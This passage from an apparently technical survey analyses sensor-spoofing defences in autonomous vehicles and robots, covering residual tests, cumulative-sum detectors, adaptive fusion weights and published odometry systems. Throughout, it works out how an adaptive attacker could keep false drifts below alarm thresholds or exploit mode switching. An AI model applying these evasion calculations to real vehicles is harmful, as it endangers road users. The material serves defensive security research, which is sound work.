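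The size of the prediction error depends on the geometry. In the earlier case, the attacker makes a real car 25 m away appear to be 32 m away. If the car is parked and the victim approaches at 20 m/s, the edge of the car, 0.9 m from its centre, starts 36 pixels from the centre of the image. One frame later, the edge is at 39.1 pixels, while the position predicted from the false distance is 38.4. This difference of 0.7 pixels could easily be lost in noise. After five frames, the edge is at 60 pixels and the prediction is 52.4, a clear difference of 7.6 pixels.

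An attacker who knows about this check can pass it by scaling both the distance and its rate of change by 1.28. The false car then appears to approach at 25.6 m/s instead of 20 m/s, so the system would take it for an oncoming car moving at 5.6 m/s. The predicted image motion would match the real image motion exactly, so a single camera cannot distinguish the two situations by the object's expansion alone.

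The height of a car's tyres in the camera image also indicates how far away the car is. With a camera 1.5 m above flat ground, the tyres of a car 25 m away appear 60 pixels below the horizon, and those of a car 32 m away appear 47 pixels below it. But tilting the camera by 0.75° shifts the image by 13 pixels, so a slope or hard braking can produce the same difference.

Other methods check whether an object moves as its label implies. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) reports a 99% detection rate against adaptive attackers with 5% false alarms. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a network that also corrects the false label. Its correction accuracy was 92.1% on nuScenes, a driving dataset, but 72.4% against adaptive attackers. Both methods target misclassified objects, so they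 would not detect a phantom pedestrian that moves like a real one.

### Deciding when a residual is too large

A residual of half a degree may be ordinary for a cheap sensor and alarming for a good one. The usual remedy is to divide by the expected noise. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define the normalised squared residual as

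d² = rᵀS⁻¹r

Here r is the residual as a column vector, and S is its covariance when there is no spoofing or fault. If the two sensors' errors are independent, S is the sum of their error covariances. When the residual is a single number, the formula divides it by its standard deviation and squares the result. When the residual has several components, the formula also accounts for correlations between their errors.

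If the noise is Gaussian, d² follows a chi-square distribution, whose average equals the number of entries in r. A designer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and looks up the threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 10.83 if r has one entry and 16.27 if it has three, such as the three angles of a full rotation.

Suppose a car turns 1.0° per frame at 10 frames a second, and its IMU measures the turn correctly. An attacker shifts the LiDAR's estimate to 1.6°, which leaves a residual of 0.6°. The standard error is 0.12° for the LiDAR's estimate and 0.09° for the IMU's, which gives 0.15° for their difference. The residual is therefore four standard deviations, so d² = 16, and a test on this one angle detects the attack in a single frame. In a test on all three angles, the same error falls just short of the threshold unless noise on the other two axes raises d² enough to cross it.

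At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about one every 28 hours, if the noise in successive frames is independent, and delays detection by only a tenth of a second.

The test depends on an accurate model of the noise. If the LiDAR's uncertainty rises until the combined noise is 0.5°, the same 0.6° error gives d² = 1.44 and passes. An adaptive system that raises a sensor's covariance in bad weather therefore also makes its alarm less sensitive. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than a Gaussian one, a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate gives a rate of nearly 1%, or about one false alarm every ten seconds.

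*Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested such conditions on drones given false satellite positions. With exponential and Laplace noise, a cumulative test of the kind described below achieved F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.76, where 1 means no missed attacks or false alarms. A neural network using the same sort of residuals scored 0.91 to 0.94. Shu and colleagues address the problem within the statistical test, using a distribution that allows for occasional large errors.

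### Adding up small errors

If the attacker adds only 0.05° per frame to the LiDAR's rotation, d² is about 0.11, ignoring noise. Each frame therefore passes the test, but the errors add up because they are all in the same direction.

Averaging the residuals makes the drift detectable. The average of n independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.15°/√n, so a drift of 0.05° per frame reaches three standard deviations when √n = 9, after 81 frames. By then 8.1 seconds have passed and the LiDAR's heading is 4° off. If the car has been driving at 20 m/s on that heading, its estimated position is also nearly 6 m to one side, more than the width of a lane.

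Engineers often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which does not need a fixed number of frames. Murguia and Ruths define it on the squared residual:

cₖ = max(0, cₖ₋₁ + d²ₖ − b)

For each frame, the system adds d² to a running total c and subtracts a constant b. It raises an alarm when c passes a threshold. Murguia and Ruths prove that c stays bounded under normal operation if b is larger than the number of entries in r. With a smaller b, noise alone would push c past any threshold. They also show how to calculate the threshold that gives a chosen false-alarm rate.

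Squaring a residual removes its sign, which distinguishes a drift from noise. In the example, the drift raises the average of d² from 1 to 1.11, while d² itself varies by about 1.4 from frame to frame. An average of squared residuals would need around 1,460 frames to reach three standard deviations, by which time the heading would be 73° off, whereas the average of signed residuals needed 81 frames.

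In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), Porter, Joshi and colleagues compared detectors of both kinds, including a running average of signed residuals that gives recent frames more weight. They point out that the chi-square test has no memory and so detects small, persistent errors poorly. They also cite simulations in which assuming independent residuals led to consistent errors in the predicted false-alarm rate, so the figure of 81 frames here is idealized.

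Shu and colleagues accumulate a likelihood ratio. For each new camera–IMU residual, their software calculates how much more probable it is if the sensors disagree than if they agree, and adds the logarithm to a running total that cannot fall below zero. At a total of 2, the system sets the IMU data aside as a precaution, and at 6 it confirms a conflict. If the logarithms are natural, these totals correspond to likelihood ratios of about 7 and 400. The checks, including the test for restoring the IMU, take 1.64 milliseconds per frame and produced no false confirmations on two standard sets of indoor recordings.

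Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) use the same idea to detect slow satellite spoofing in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*. They compare the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance calculated from the car's motion sensors. They normalise the difference, subtract its usual level, accumulate what is left, and pass both the total and the signed residual to a neural network. They also give the network a flag for missing data so that it can distinguish a gap from agreement. They assume that the attacker has not touched the motion sensors and leave coordinated attacks out of scope.

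### What an attacker who knows the test can hide

The 0.05° drift is a modest attack. Murguia and Ruths consider a stronger attacker who knows the filter and can read and replace the true measurements, as an intruder in the vehicle's software might. This attacker can cancel the natural noise and hold the residual at any chosen value, which gives the following limits for the turning car.

| Test | Largest steady false turn that raises no alarm |
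|---|---|
| d² in each frame, threshold 10.83 | 0.49° per frame, or 4.9° a second |
| Cumulative sum of d², with b = 1.5 | 0.18° per frame, or 1.8° a second |
| Average of the last 81 signed residuals, limit of three standard deviations | 0.05° per frame, or 0.5° a second |

Because b must be larger than 1, the cumulative sum of d² never triggers an alarm for a steady error of one standard deviation (0.15° per frame), however low the alarm threshold is.

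*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes checking whether residuals scatter randomly around zero, which prevents an attacker from keeping them on one side. The best remaining attack pushes residuals up to the threshold as often as possible and keeps the rest just below zero. If half of the residuals must be negative, the attacker in the first row of the table could still average about 0.25° per frame. A signed average over many frames would catch that quickly, so it is more useful against a drift than the randomness check.

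Porter and colleagues tested a more active defence called dynamic watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the measurements respond as they should. An attacker who does not know the signal cannot easily reproduce the response. On a Segway robot following a path, the method caught attacks that the chi-square test, the cumulative sum and the running average missed. Its mathematical guarantee covers only linear systems, so it does not apply to a car that turns sharply or skids.

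### A drift that looks like gyroscope bias

An uncorrected gyroscope bias limits how small a drift longer averaging can expose. Suppose the car turns 1.0° per frame and the LiDAR correctly measures 1.0°, but the gyroscope has a bias of −0.05° per frame and measures 0.95°. The residual is +0.05° in every frame, the same as a false LiDAR drift of +0.05° per frame would produce with a perfect gyroscope. No test on this residual can separate the two cases.

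Motion estimators make the problem worse because they normally estimate the gyroscope's bias by comparing it with the camera or the LiDAR. When an attack makes the LiDAR drift, the estimator treats the 0.05° disagreement as gyroscope bias and adds it to the gyroscope's readings. The residual then shrinks to zero, and the test no longer detects the attack. If the system later rejects the LiDAR data and falls back on dead reckoning, the correction still adds 0.5° of false rotation a second, and the heading is 30° off after a minute.

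Shu and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with unspoofed sensors in moving vehicles. When their test detects a conflict, they freeze the bias at its last value from when the camera and IMU agreed, so that the estimator cannot absorb the mismatch. This protects against attacks that the test detects, but a drift that starts too small for the test to detect can corrupt the bias before the freeze.

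A better gyroscope limits how large a false bias an attacker can introduce. A bias of 0.05° per frame is 1,800° an hour, while the bias of the gyroscope on the Boreas car drifts by about 0.1° an hour. An estimator for that car could reject such a large change, but on a cheap gyroscope a bias of that size is believable. Bias is easiest to isolate when the car is parked, because its true rotation is zero and any steady reading must be bias, provided that no one is disturbing the sensor with sound.

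When the LiDAR and gyroscope disagree, the camera can also help identify which is wrong. If it agrees with the gyroscope, the LiDAR is probably at fault. If it agrees with the LiDAR, the gyroscope probably has a bias, unless the attacker has falsified the camera and LiDAR together.

### Using the camera's motion to check everything else

*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, 2025) presents a complete detector built around this use of the camera. It extends PhyScout, which all three had worked on with other colleagues, from cars to other robots. The detector uses ordinary geometry rather than a neural network and runs on a CPU.

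The detector's global check tests the vehicle's reported motion. The software finds corner-like points in each image, works out their 3D positions from several recent frames, and moves them according to the vehicle's odometry. It then projects them into the new image, matches each to a nearby observed point and calculates the average error. An error above 40 signals false odometry. False satellite positioning leaves the odometry correct and the error low, so the detector identifies it by a low error combined with a sudden jump in position.

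The printed rule for that second case wrongly requires the change in position to be below its threshold. The accompanying text requires it to be above, as does the rule in PhyScout. A detector built from the printed formula would raise alarms in normal driving and miss the jump.

The local check applies the same method to the points inside each object's box. If a box vanishes but the points are still where the software predicts, the object is probably still there and something has hidden it. If the label changes while the points stay consistent, the system has probably misclassified the object. PhyScout also checks for phantoms by testing the reported distance as described above, but the 2025 paper gives no separate rule for them. The paper gives the threshold for the local checks as 20 in the text but 10 in the graphs.

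Xu, Deng and Zhang tested the detector with Apollo in Carla, a driving simulator. In one attack they shifted the car's reported sideways position by 0.2 m per frame for ten frames. The car steered to correct the nonexistent error and hit a roadside obstacle. The reprojection error rose to 132, more than three times the threshold.

Across four types of attack, the detector succeeded 99.5% of the time outside fog, with delays of 64 to 82 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s travels about 1.5 m in that time. In PhyScout's tests, false data took 208 milliseconds to pass through Apollo to the controls, so an alarm could arrive before the car acted on the data. For comparison, DetectorGuard, a defence against attacks that hide obstacles, detected 74% of them. The track-and-label method of Man and colleagues detected 99% of misclassifications but took 435 milliseconds.

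In fog, all three detected nothing. The object detector and the point-finding software both need a clear image, and the boxes flickered. False alarms also occurred at highway speeds, where the software found fewer stable points and matched some of them wrongly. Xu, Deng and Zhang do not give the false alarm rate, so the 99.5% cannot be weighed against it.

The size of the simulated attack also matters. A false shift of 0.2 m per frame adds up to 2 m in ten frames, while the drift of 0.05° per frame in the turning-car example would displace a car at 20 m/s by only about 9 cm in the same time. The detector would probably miss this drift because it adjusts the estimated pose to minimize the error before measuring it. The adjustment cannot correct for a large false motion, which makes the software match the wrong points, but it can remove the error from a small one, which leaves the matches correct.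 The detector also has no cumulative test that could reveal the drift.

Xu, Deng and Zhang simulated the attacks by redirecting Apollo's internal messages and replacing the finished position or obstacle list with false values, leaving the sensor signals unaltered. They chose this method because it gives a steadier attack than real equipment would. It also guaranteed the detector a reliable reference, because the camera images were always genuine. The results show that genuine camera images can expose false output further down the chain, but the simulation did not test false output produced by laser pulses or sound, which may have side effects.

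The real-world tests used a small ground robot with a camera and an IMU but no LiDAR. The only attacks were printed patches that hid a stop sign or changed its label, so the tests did not cover IMU spoofing. PhyScout's test, run indoors at 1 m/s from a starting distance of 5 m, detected every altered sign and raised no alarms for normal ones. At that speed, the camera has far more time to track each point than it has on a highway.

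PhyScout's developers acknowledge that relying on the camera alone creates a single point of failure, but they argue that a camera is hard to fool on this scale because the points are spread across the whole image. In a KITTI scene at a traffic light, they had to move more than 62% of the points by 15 pixels each to affect the result. They also optimized patches of up to 96 by 96 pixels, but these produced average errors below 5, well under the threshold of 40.

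Both experiments measured how hard it is to cause a false alarm by raising the error. An attacker who wants to hide a false LiDAR or IMU motion has to keep the error low instead, by moving most of the image's points to match the false motion.

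## Setting the weights in a motion estimator

A residual shows that two sensors disagree, but the vehicle still needs one estimate of its speed and position. The trust weights determine that estimate, and therefore how much damage a spoofed sensor does while the disagreement is unresolved.

### Inverse-variance weighting

Suppose a car is driving at exactly 10 m/s. Its camera measures 10.0 m/s, with a standard error σ of 0.2. Dead reckoning from the inertial sensor gives 10.1, with a σ of 0.3. The LiDAR is normally the most precise of the three, with a σ of 0.1, but an attacker is spoofing it, so it reads 13.0.

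The standard rule picks the speed v that minimizes the sum of squared errors, each divided by that sensor's variance:

Σ (zᵢ − v)² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading of sensor i. The solution is a weighted average in which each weight is the inverse of the variance, wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²:

v = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The camera gets a weight of 25, the inertial sensor 11.1 and the LiDAR 100. The LiDAR therefore has 73% of the total weight, and the estimate is 12.2 m/s.

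If the errors are independent, average out to zero and have the stated variances, no other unbiased weighted average is more precise. Spoofing breaks the second condition, because the errors no longer average out to zero. The formula gives the result a standard error of 1/√136.1, or 0.086 m/s, which depends only on the weights and would be the same if all three sensors agreed. The estimate is wrong by 2.2 m/s, about 26 times its stated uncertainty, and the output gives the car's control software no indication of the error.

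A Kalman filter applies the same rule with covariance matrices in place of single variances, so the weight can differ by direction. A LiDAR, for example, can count heavily for sideways motion and hardly at all for forward motion.

If the software raises the LiDAR's σ from 0.1 to 3, the LiDAR's weight falls from 100 to 0.11 and the estimate returns to 10.0 m/s. Adaptive methods differ in how they arrive at the larger σ.

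### Raising the covariance

The value of 3 can be estimated from the measurements. The camera and the inertial sensor together give 10.03 m/s, with a variance of 0.028, and the LiDAR's residual against that average is 2.97. Covariance matching sets the LiDAR's variance to the value that would make a residual of this size typical, which is 2.97² − 0.028 = 8.79, or a σ of 2.96.

This method needs no alarm threshold, and it restores the LiDAR's weight when the residual shrinks, which suits a car driving through a patch of fog. Its weakness is that it depends on the reference used to measure the residuals. If the software measures them from the fused estimate of 12.2 instead, the LiDAR is off by only 0.8, while the camera is off by 2.2 and the inertial sensor by 2.1. Matching the variances to those residuals penalizes the two unspoofed sensors more than the spoofed one and moves the estimate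 to 12.4.

Leaving each sensor out of its own reference fixes the problem here because only one sensor is giving false readings. Leaving a sensor out is harder in a running filter, because the prediction already depends on the LiDAR's earlier readings.

Small spoofed offsets also get through. If the attacker makes the LiDAR read only 0.19 m/s more than the other two sensors, the residual is one standard deviation and the LiDAR keeps its full weight. The estimate shifts by 0.14 m/s, or 1.4 m over ten seconds. With this rule, a larger offset shifts the estimate less, because the weight falls faster than the offset grows. However, about a third of genuine readings also exceed one standard deviation and lose weight. Estimating the variance from many residuals at once reduces this unnecessary loss of weight.

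### Capping the pull of an outlier

A robust loss replaces the squared error with a function that grows more slowly for large errors. The Huber loss, a common choice, is quadratic up to k standard deviations (typically k = 1.345) and linear beyond that, so a measurement's influence on the estimate stops growing at that point.

Robust losses work best on many separate measurements, such as the thousands of points in a LiDAR scan. If 1% of the points have an error of 30 standard deviations, a plain average moves by 0.3 standard deviations, while the Huber estimate moves by less than 0.02. Because the software does not need to identify the false points, robust losses are a good defence against a small cluster of injected points in an otherwise genuine scan.

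However, applying the Huber loss to the three speeds makes the estimate worse. A capped measurement pulls with a strength of k/σ, which is 5k for the camera, 3.3k for the inertial sensor and 10k for the LiDAR. The LiDAR pulls harder than the other two combined, so the estimate settles at 12.9 m/s. A robust loss protects against bad measurements that have a minority of the total pull, but one very precise sensor can have the majority.

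Some losses, such as the Cauchy loss, go further and let the pull of an extreme outlier fade towards zero. With its usual setting, the Cauchy loss gives 10.1 m/s if the search starts from the inertial prediction, but 13.0 m/s if it starts from the fixed-weight average of 12.2 m/s. Both answers are stable, so the result depends on where the search starts.

### Rejecting the measurement

Rejection discards any measurement whose residual exceeds a limit, often three standard deviations. The spoofed LiDAR reading is 15 standard deviations from those of the other two sensors, so the software drops it and the estimate is 10.0 m/s. Gross errors then have no influence on the estimate, which neither of the previous methods guarantees.

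However, a false reading within the limit keeps its full weight. The attacker can hold the LiDAR reading 0.58 m/s above those of the other sensors and shift the estimate by 0.43 m/s, three times as much as covariance matching allowed.

The width of the limit matters too. *SA-LIVO* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that fuses LiDAR, camera and inertial data, traces one failure of another system, FAST-LIVO2, to a limit that grew too wide. A person carried the sensors through a narrow corner of a stairwell, where the images were black and the LiDAR scans contained too little structure to fix the scanner's position. FAST-LIVO2 accepts a LiDAR point if it lies within three standard deviations of a mapped surface, and that standard deviation includes the uncertainty of the scanner's position. As that uncertainty grew, the limit widened until the program accepted surfaces on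 another level of the stairwell. Its height estimate dropped by about a metre and stayed there. SA-LIVO leaves the position uncertainty out of the limit, and its estimate finished within 1 cm of the starting height.

Nobody attacked the scanner in the stairwell, but an attacker could try to produce the same sequence by blinding the camera and then injecting false points once the limit has widened.

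A narrow limit, by contrast, can make the software reject correct measurements. If the estimate has already drifted and its stated uncertainty is small, the measurements that would correct it fall outside the limit.

### Switching to another estimator

The last method changes the set of sensors the estimator uses. A vehicle might stop using LiDAR and continue with camera and inertial data, or with inertial data alone. This makes sense when a sensor is useless for minutes at a time, because dropping it keeps its bad data out of the estimate and saves the time spent processing them.

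Switching away from a suspect sensor requires a healthy alternative, which is usually less precise. In the speed example, dropping the LiDAR roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.086 to 0.17 m/s. With the inertial sensor alone, the standard error is 0.3 m/s and growing. An attacker may not need to fake a sensor convincingly, because a crude attack that triggers the switch leaves the vehicle with a weaker estimator, or with one that the attacker can spoof more easily.

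Published systems combine these four methods. Developers designed these systems for smoke, darkness and bare corridors, so all the gains below were measured against faults, not spoofing.

### Super Odometry: predicting which direction will fail

*Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Super Odometry, which runs on drones, legged robots and ground vehicles. It has four levels of response and starts with the one that needs the least computation, selecting the image and LiDAR features that it can match most reliably. If that is not enough, it changes the LiDAR's weight in individual directions, then drops a whole sensor, and finally falls back on a neural network that estimates motion from the IMU alone.

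The direction weights address the tunnel problem described earlier. A flat surface fixes a robot's position only at right angles to itself, so smooth walls and a floor leave its position along a corridor almost unconstrained. For every LiDAR point that it matches to a surface, the software calculates how strongly that surface constrains each of six motions, three displacements and three rotations. It labels the point with the motion that it constrains most and counts the labels. The score for motion i is

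γᵢ = 6Nᵢ / N

where Nᵢ is the number of points with label i and N is the total. If the labels are spread evenly, every score is 1. If only 100 of 6,000 points constrain forward motion, its score is 0.1. The LiDAR then counts for little in that direction, and the motion estimate from the camera or the inertial network gets the complement, 0.9.

The software does this before it aligns the scan. This is an advantage over residuals, which appear only after a bad alignment has produced a wrong answer.

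The score is seriously limited against spoofing because it measures how much useful shape a scan contains, and a false scan can contain plenty. If false surfaces facing in every direction caused the LiDAR in the speed example to report 13.0 m/s, its score and weight would both stay high. An attacker who added a false end wall to a corridor could even raise the LiDAR's forward weight above what the real corridor would justify.

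To test how the estimator responds to losing a sensor, Zhao and colleagues blocked a LiDAR with cardboard during a ten-minute run. With the side view blocked, the LiDAR's sideways weight fell to 60% and that of visual odometry rose to 40%. With the front and back blocked, the same shift occurred in the forward direction. With the whole LiDAR covered, its weight fell to 10% in all directions and the camera's rose to 90%. When they then blocked the camera, the LiDAR's weight returned to over 90%. The largest position error in the run was 18 cm. The software disables a sensor if its contribution stays below 10% for two to four seconds, limits that Zhao and colleagues chose by experiment.

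The weights also changed in tests without cardboard. In a multi-storey building, the LiDAR had 25–30% of the weight and the camera 70–75%. Outdoors, where there was more structure for the LiDAR to detect and glare affected the camera, the LiDAR's vertical weight rose to 60%. In a dark hospital corridor, a vehicle covered 668 m at up to 5 m/s, and the camera supplied much of the forward constraint in the middle section.

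In a single run, a legged robot walked 2,966 m through 13 kinds of difficult conditions, including smoke, glass corridors and dark stairs, and its estimated end point was 20 cm off. That is impressive, but end-point error is a poor measure of accuracy along the path, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

The benchmark results are more informative. On eight sequences from SubT-MRS, a dataset Zhao and other colleagues had published earlier, Super Odometry had the lowest position error on every sequence, averaging 0.27 m. The other systems were entries in an open competition that allowed offline processing and loop closure, which corrects the path when the robot recognizes a place it has already visited. Super Odometry ran in real time without loop closure.

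Zhao and colleagues report a 54% improvement over the second-best entry, using an average error of 0.588 m for that entry. But that entry's eight listed errors average 0.438 m, which makes the improvement 38%. The comparison is between complete systems, so it does not show how much the adaptive weights contributed.

The inertial fallback is a network trained on more than 100 hours of recordings from vehicles, drones, legged robots and people. On average, its position error was 35.5% lower than the next-best inertial network's. While the camera and LiDAR work well, the network continues to be trained in use to match their fused estimate. In one test, 45 seconds of driving adapted it from a small ground robot to a full-size all-terrain vehicle. The vehicle then drove figures of eight in and out of dense smoke while the system switched smoothly between LiDAR and inertial estimates.

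This training loop has the same vulnerability as the gyroscope bias correction described earlier. If a spoofed LiDAR dominates the fused estimate during those 45 seconds, the network learns false motion, and the error remains after the software drops the LiDAR. Adaptation changes only a small add-on and leaves the original network fixed, so a defender could discard the add-on and return to the original.

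Zhao and colleagues report about 200 km and 800 hours of operation, but no test included an attack. The cardboard test comes closest, and it resembles jamming because it removes data without adding false data.

### SA-LIVO: estimating the camera's noise

Super Odometry adjusts the LiDAR's weight and gives the camera what is left. SA-LIVO adjusts only the camera's weight. Cao and colleagues observe that a weak measurement does little harm because the other sensors outweigh it, but a wrong measurement with a small σ dominates the result.

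Their first correction is covariance matching, applied to hundreds of image points at once. For each new image, the software compares brightness at those points with what earlier images predict. It then calculates

κ = Σ (rⱼ² − pⱼ) / Σ σⱼ²

where rⱼ is the residual at point j, pⱼ is the part that uncertainty about the camera's position would explain, and σⱼ² is the expected noise. If κ is 9, the noise variance is nine times what the model assumed, and the filter divides the weight of the whole image by nine. A value below 1 changes nothing. The software includes the outliers in this calculation, because the points that survive outlier rejection can look normal even when the image as a whole is bad.

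The second correction handles errors shared by all points in an image, such as those from a late time stamp or a slightly rotated camera. Averaging more points does not reduce these errors. If the random errors average down to 0.2 cm and the shared error is 1 cm, the true uncertainty is about 1 cm, but the inverse-variance formula would use 0.2 cm and give the image 26 times too much weight. SA-LIVO estimates the size of the shared error as it runs and uses the estimate to cap the camera's weight in each direction.

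Cao and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed noise directly by switching off one component at a time. On six difficult indoor sequences, the average position error was 0.066 m for the full system and 0.105 m without the noise scale. One stairwell accounts for much of that difference. Excluding it lowers the error reduction from 37% to about 23%. On nine easier sequences, every version averaged 0.020 to 0.022 m, so adaptation made practically no difference.

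LiDAR and inertial data alone gave an error of 0.087 m on the difficult sequences, and adding the camera with fixed noise made the result worse.

None of the tests included an attack, and the design seems poorly suited to handling a spoofed LiDAR. It estimates the shared camera error from the camera's disagreement with the prediction and the LiDAR, and it never lowers the LiDAR's weight. In the speed example, a rule that always attributes the disagreement to the camera would raise the camera's σ to 2.7 and return 12.7 m/s, a worse estimate than fixed weights give.

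As another safeguard, SA-LIVO rejects LiDAR points that lie too far from the mapped surface. A false speed of 3 m/s moves a scan by 30 cm in a tenth of a second, and most of the affected points would probably fail that check. But a shift of a centimetre or two per scan is within the roughly 3 cm of noise the system assumes, so a patient attacker could make the system give its camera less and less weight.

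### F-LIVO: weighting each LiDAR point

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F-LIVO*, take the opposite approach and adapt the noise of the LiDAR. For each point, the software fits a plane to the neighbouring points on the map and judges how good a plane it is. The variance of that point's residual is

R = σ₀² (1 + c·λ / (K·s))

Here σ₀ is 1 cm, λ is the squared thickness of the patch, K is the number of neighbours, s is a flatness score with a minimum of 0.1, and c is a constant of 3,000 per square metre. With five neighbours, a patch 3 cm thick and a flatness score of 0.5, the variance roughly doubles and σ rises to 1.4 cm. With five neighbours, a patch 10 cm thick and the minimum flatness score, σ rises to 7.8 cm and the point has about a sixtieth of its normal weight.

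Dai and colleagues ran the system with and without this adjustment, keeping everything else the same. They used recordings in which the LiDAR faced blank walls or mostly bare ground, or in which sunlight overexposed the camera. Each route ended roughly where it began, so the table gives the error at the end of the route.

| Recording | Fixed noise | Adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR degraded, route 0 | 7.1 cm, 1.70° | 7.5 cm, 0.39° |
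| Camera and LiDAR degraded, route 1 | 9.8 cm, 1.01° | 4.7 cm, 0.25° |
| Camera and LiDAR degraded, route 2 | 21.9 cm, 2.25° | 13.7 cm, 0.23° |
| LiDAR degraded | 18.7 cm, 1.32° | 12.6 cm, 0.82° |
| Camera overexposed | 7.9 cm, 0.41° | 6.2 cm, 0.26° |

Heading error fell on every route, by a factor of nearly ten on one. Position error fell on four routes and rose slightly on the fifth. Both are end-point errors, so they have the same weakness as Super Odometry's 20 cm figure.

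No recording included an attack, but Dai and colleagues describe a similar fault. Glass and multiple reflections can create a thin, dense, flat surface in the LiDAR data that does not exist. The formula gives this surface a high weight because its points fit a plane well, even though the plane is not real. False points that an attacker arranged neatly on a plane would also get a high weight. To catch reflections, Dai and colleagues suggest using extra evidence, such as the strength of the returned light or whether the distance stays consistent over time.

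### FIRE-LIVWO: changing modes at a threshold

*FIRE-LIVWO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested mode switching on a wheeled robot in coal-mine tunnels. The robot carried a camera, LiDAR, IMU, radar and wheel sensors, but used only the first three in good conditions.

Two scores determine which sensors the system uses. The first estimates from the camera image how much light gets through the air. When it falls to 0.4 or below, the system adds the radar's speed measurements and reduces the influence of the camera. The second is the ratio between how tightly the LiDAR alignment is constrained in its best and worst directions. When it reaches 40, the system adds the wheel sensors. If both scores cross their limits, the system uses all five sensors. In the densest smoke the first score dropped to 0.02, and in a bare, straight tunnel the second peaked at 114.

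The full system's error averaged 5.7 m at 20 surveyed points. It rose to 15.4 m without the wheel sensors and to 24.0 m without the wheel sensors or radar. With the wheel sensors but no radar, the system lost track in the smoke.

Hu and colleagues present these figures as support for adaptive switching, but each comparison also removes a sensor. They did not run all five sensors continuously with fixed weights, so they have no measured gain over fixed noise to compare with those of SA-LIVO and F-LIVO. Most of the benefit may have come from the radar and wheel sensors.

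They did not test an attack either. The additional sensors would help against one because the attacker would have to falsify them too, but the switching is easier to exploit. The first score depends on the camera image alone, so anyone who can fill the air with smoke or wash out the image can choose when the robot stops relying on its camera.

### Weights that a network learns

In the systems described so far, engineers wrote the formulas that set the sensor weights. Neural networks for visual-inertial odometry can instead learn the weights from data in two ways.

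One is to predict an uncertainty along with the motion. The inertial network in Super Odometry outputs a velocity and a variance for each axis. For one axis, the training penalty is

½ (v − v̂)² / σ² + ½ ln σ²

where v is the true velocity and v̂ the predicted one. The first term makes errors expensive when the network gives a small variance, and the second makes a large variance expensive in itself. The total is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to give larger variances for the kinds of motion that it predicts badly. An estimator can use that variance directly in inverse-variance weighting. The network has learned it from genuine recordings, however, and a false IMU signal that resembles ordinary motion would give it no reason to report a large one.

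The other way is attention, where the weights depend on the features of all the sensors together. *On the Geometry of Learned Representations in Event-Based Multi-Modal Egomotion Estimation* (Silvestrini and Ceresoli, 2026) examines the inner workings of such a network, which estimates a spacecraft's velocity during a simulated descent to the Moon. The network receives the craft's orientation angles, its rotation rates, a series of distance measurements and data from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures. It turns these inputs into seven feature vectors, four of them from the camera, and attention calculates how much each vector draws on the others.

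Attention shifted towards the inertial features during fast rotation and towards the camera when the image motion was steady. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but it makes physical sense, because fast rotation blurs the camera images while a gyroscope still measures the rotation well.

The evidence is a set of attention maps, and Silvestrini and Ceresoli cautiously describe the pattern as consistent with a dependence on rotation speed. Attention weights also do not fully measure how much the network relies on each sensor. Some connections carry features around the attention step, so a sensor with a low attention weight can still affect the result.

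Silvestrini and Ceresoli also found that the network's internal features give some warning of large errors. One measure, the distance of the features from their usual values, ranked a high-error moment above an ordinary one 81% of the time. This distance was also more than twice as large at high speed as at low speed, so it may partly be detecting fast motion. They say that these indicators are not calibrated uncertainties and still need testing with degraded sensors.

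Their finding suggests an attack that they did not test. The network receives its rotation rates from the inertial data, and attention appears to move towards the inertial features when those rates are high. If sound made a gyroscope register a fast rotation that was not happening, the network might rely more on the falsified sensor. Researchers could check this without special equipment by adding false rotation rates to the recorded inputs and measuring the attention weights and the velocity error.

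## Setting the weights in a camera–LiDAR neural network

A motion estimator averages speeds or angles, so a sensor's trust weight is its share of that average. In an object-detection network, the camera and LiDAR branches instead produce grids of features or lists of candidate objects, and the weights determine how much each branch affects the final list of detected objects.

### Equal weights and fixed rules

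The simplest design always gives both sensors the same weight. Kang and Wang (2025), in *A LiDAR - camera fusion detection method based on weight allocation*, report that earlier methods usually did this. They replaced the even split with a small network that sets the weights from the amount of rain, and the detector's average confidence rose. However, higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and they used only the small trial version of nuScenes.

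Autoware Universe, a version of the open-source driving system mentioned earlier, uses a rule to decide which LiDAR clusters count as objects. It groups neighbouring LiDAR points into clusters, projects each cluster into the image and keeps only those whose overlap with the boxes from the camera's detector exceeds a threshold. The camera can therefore reject a LiDAR cluster but cannot add an object that the LiDAR missed.

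Yoshida, Sato and colleagues tested this design in a driving simulator for their 2025 NDSS security symposium poster, *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*. They deleted LiDAR points from parked cars in the vehicle's path, at rates measured in earlier physical attacks on moving vehicles. With LiDAR alone, the vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs. After they added the camera, they tried two neural detectors alongside the clustering: CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, and PointPainting, which attaches image labels to LiDAR points. The vehicle still hit the car in all five runs with each detector.

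Five runs per setting are too few to rule out a small benefit from the camera, but the design explains the result. Without LiDAR points, there is no cluster for the camera to confirm and nothing for PointPainting to label, so the vehicle can crash even when its camera has correctly detected the parked car. Letting the camera add objects by itself would fix this, but it would also let a projector create phantom objects.

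### Attention weights

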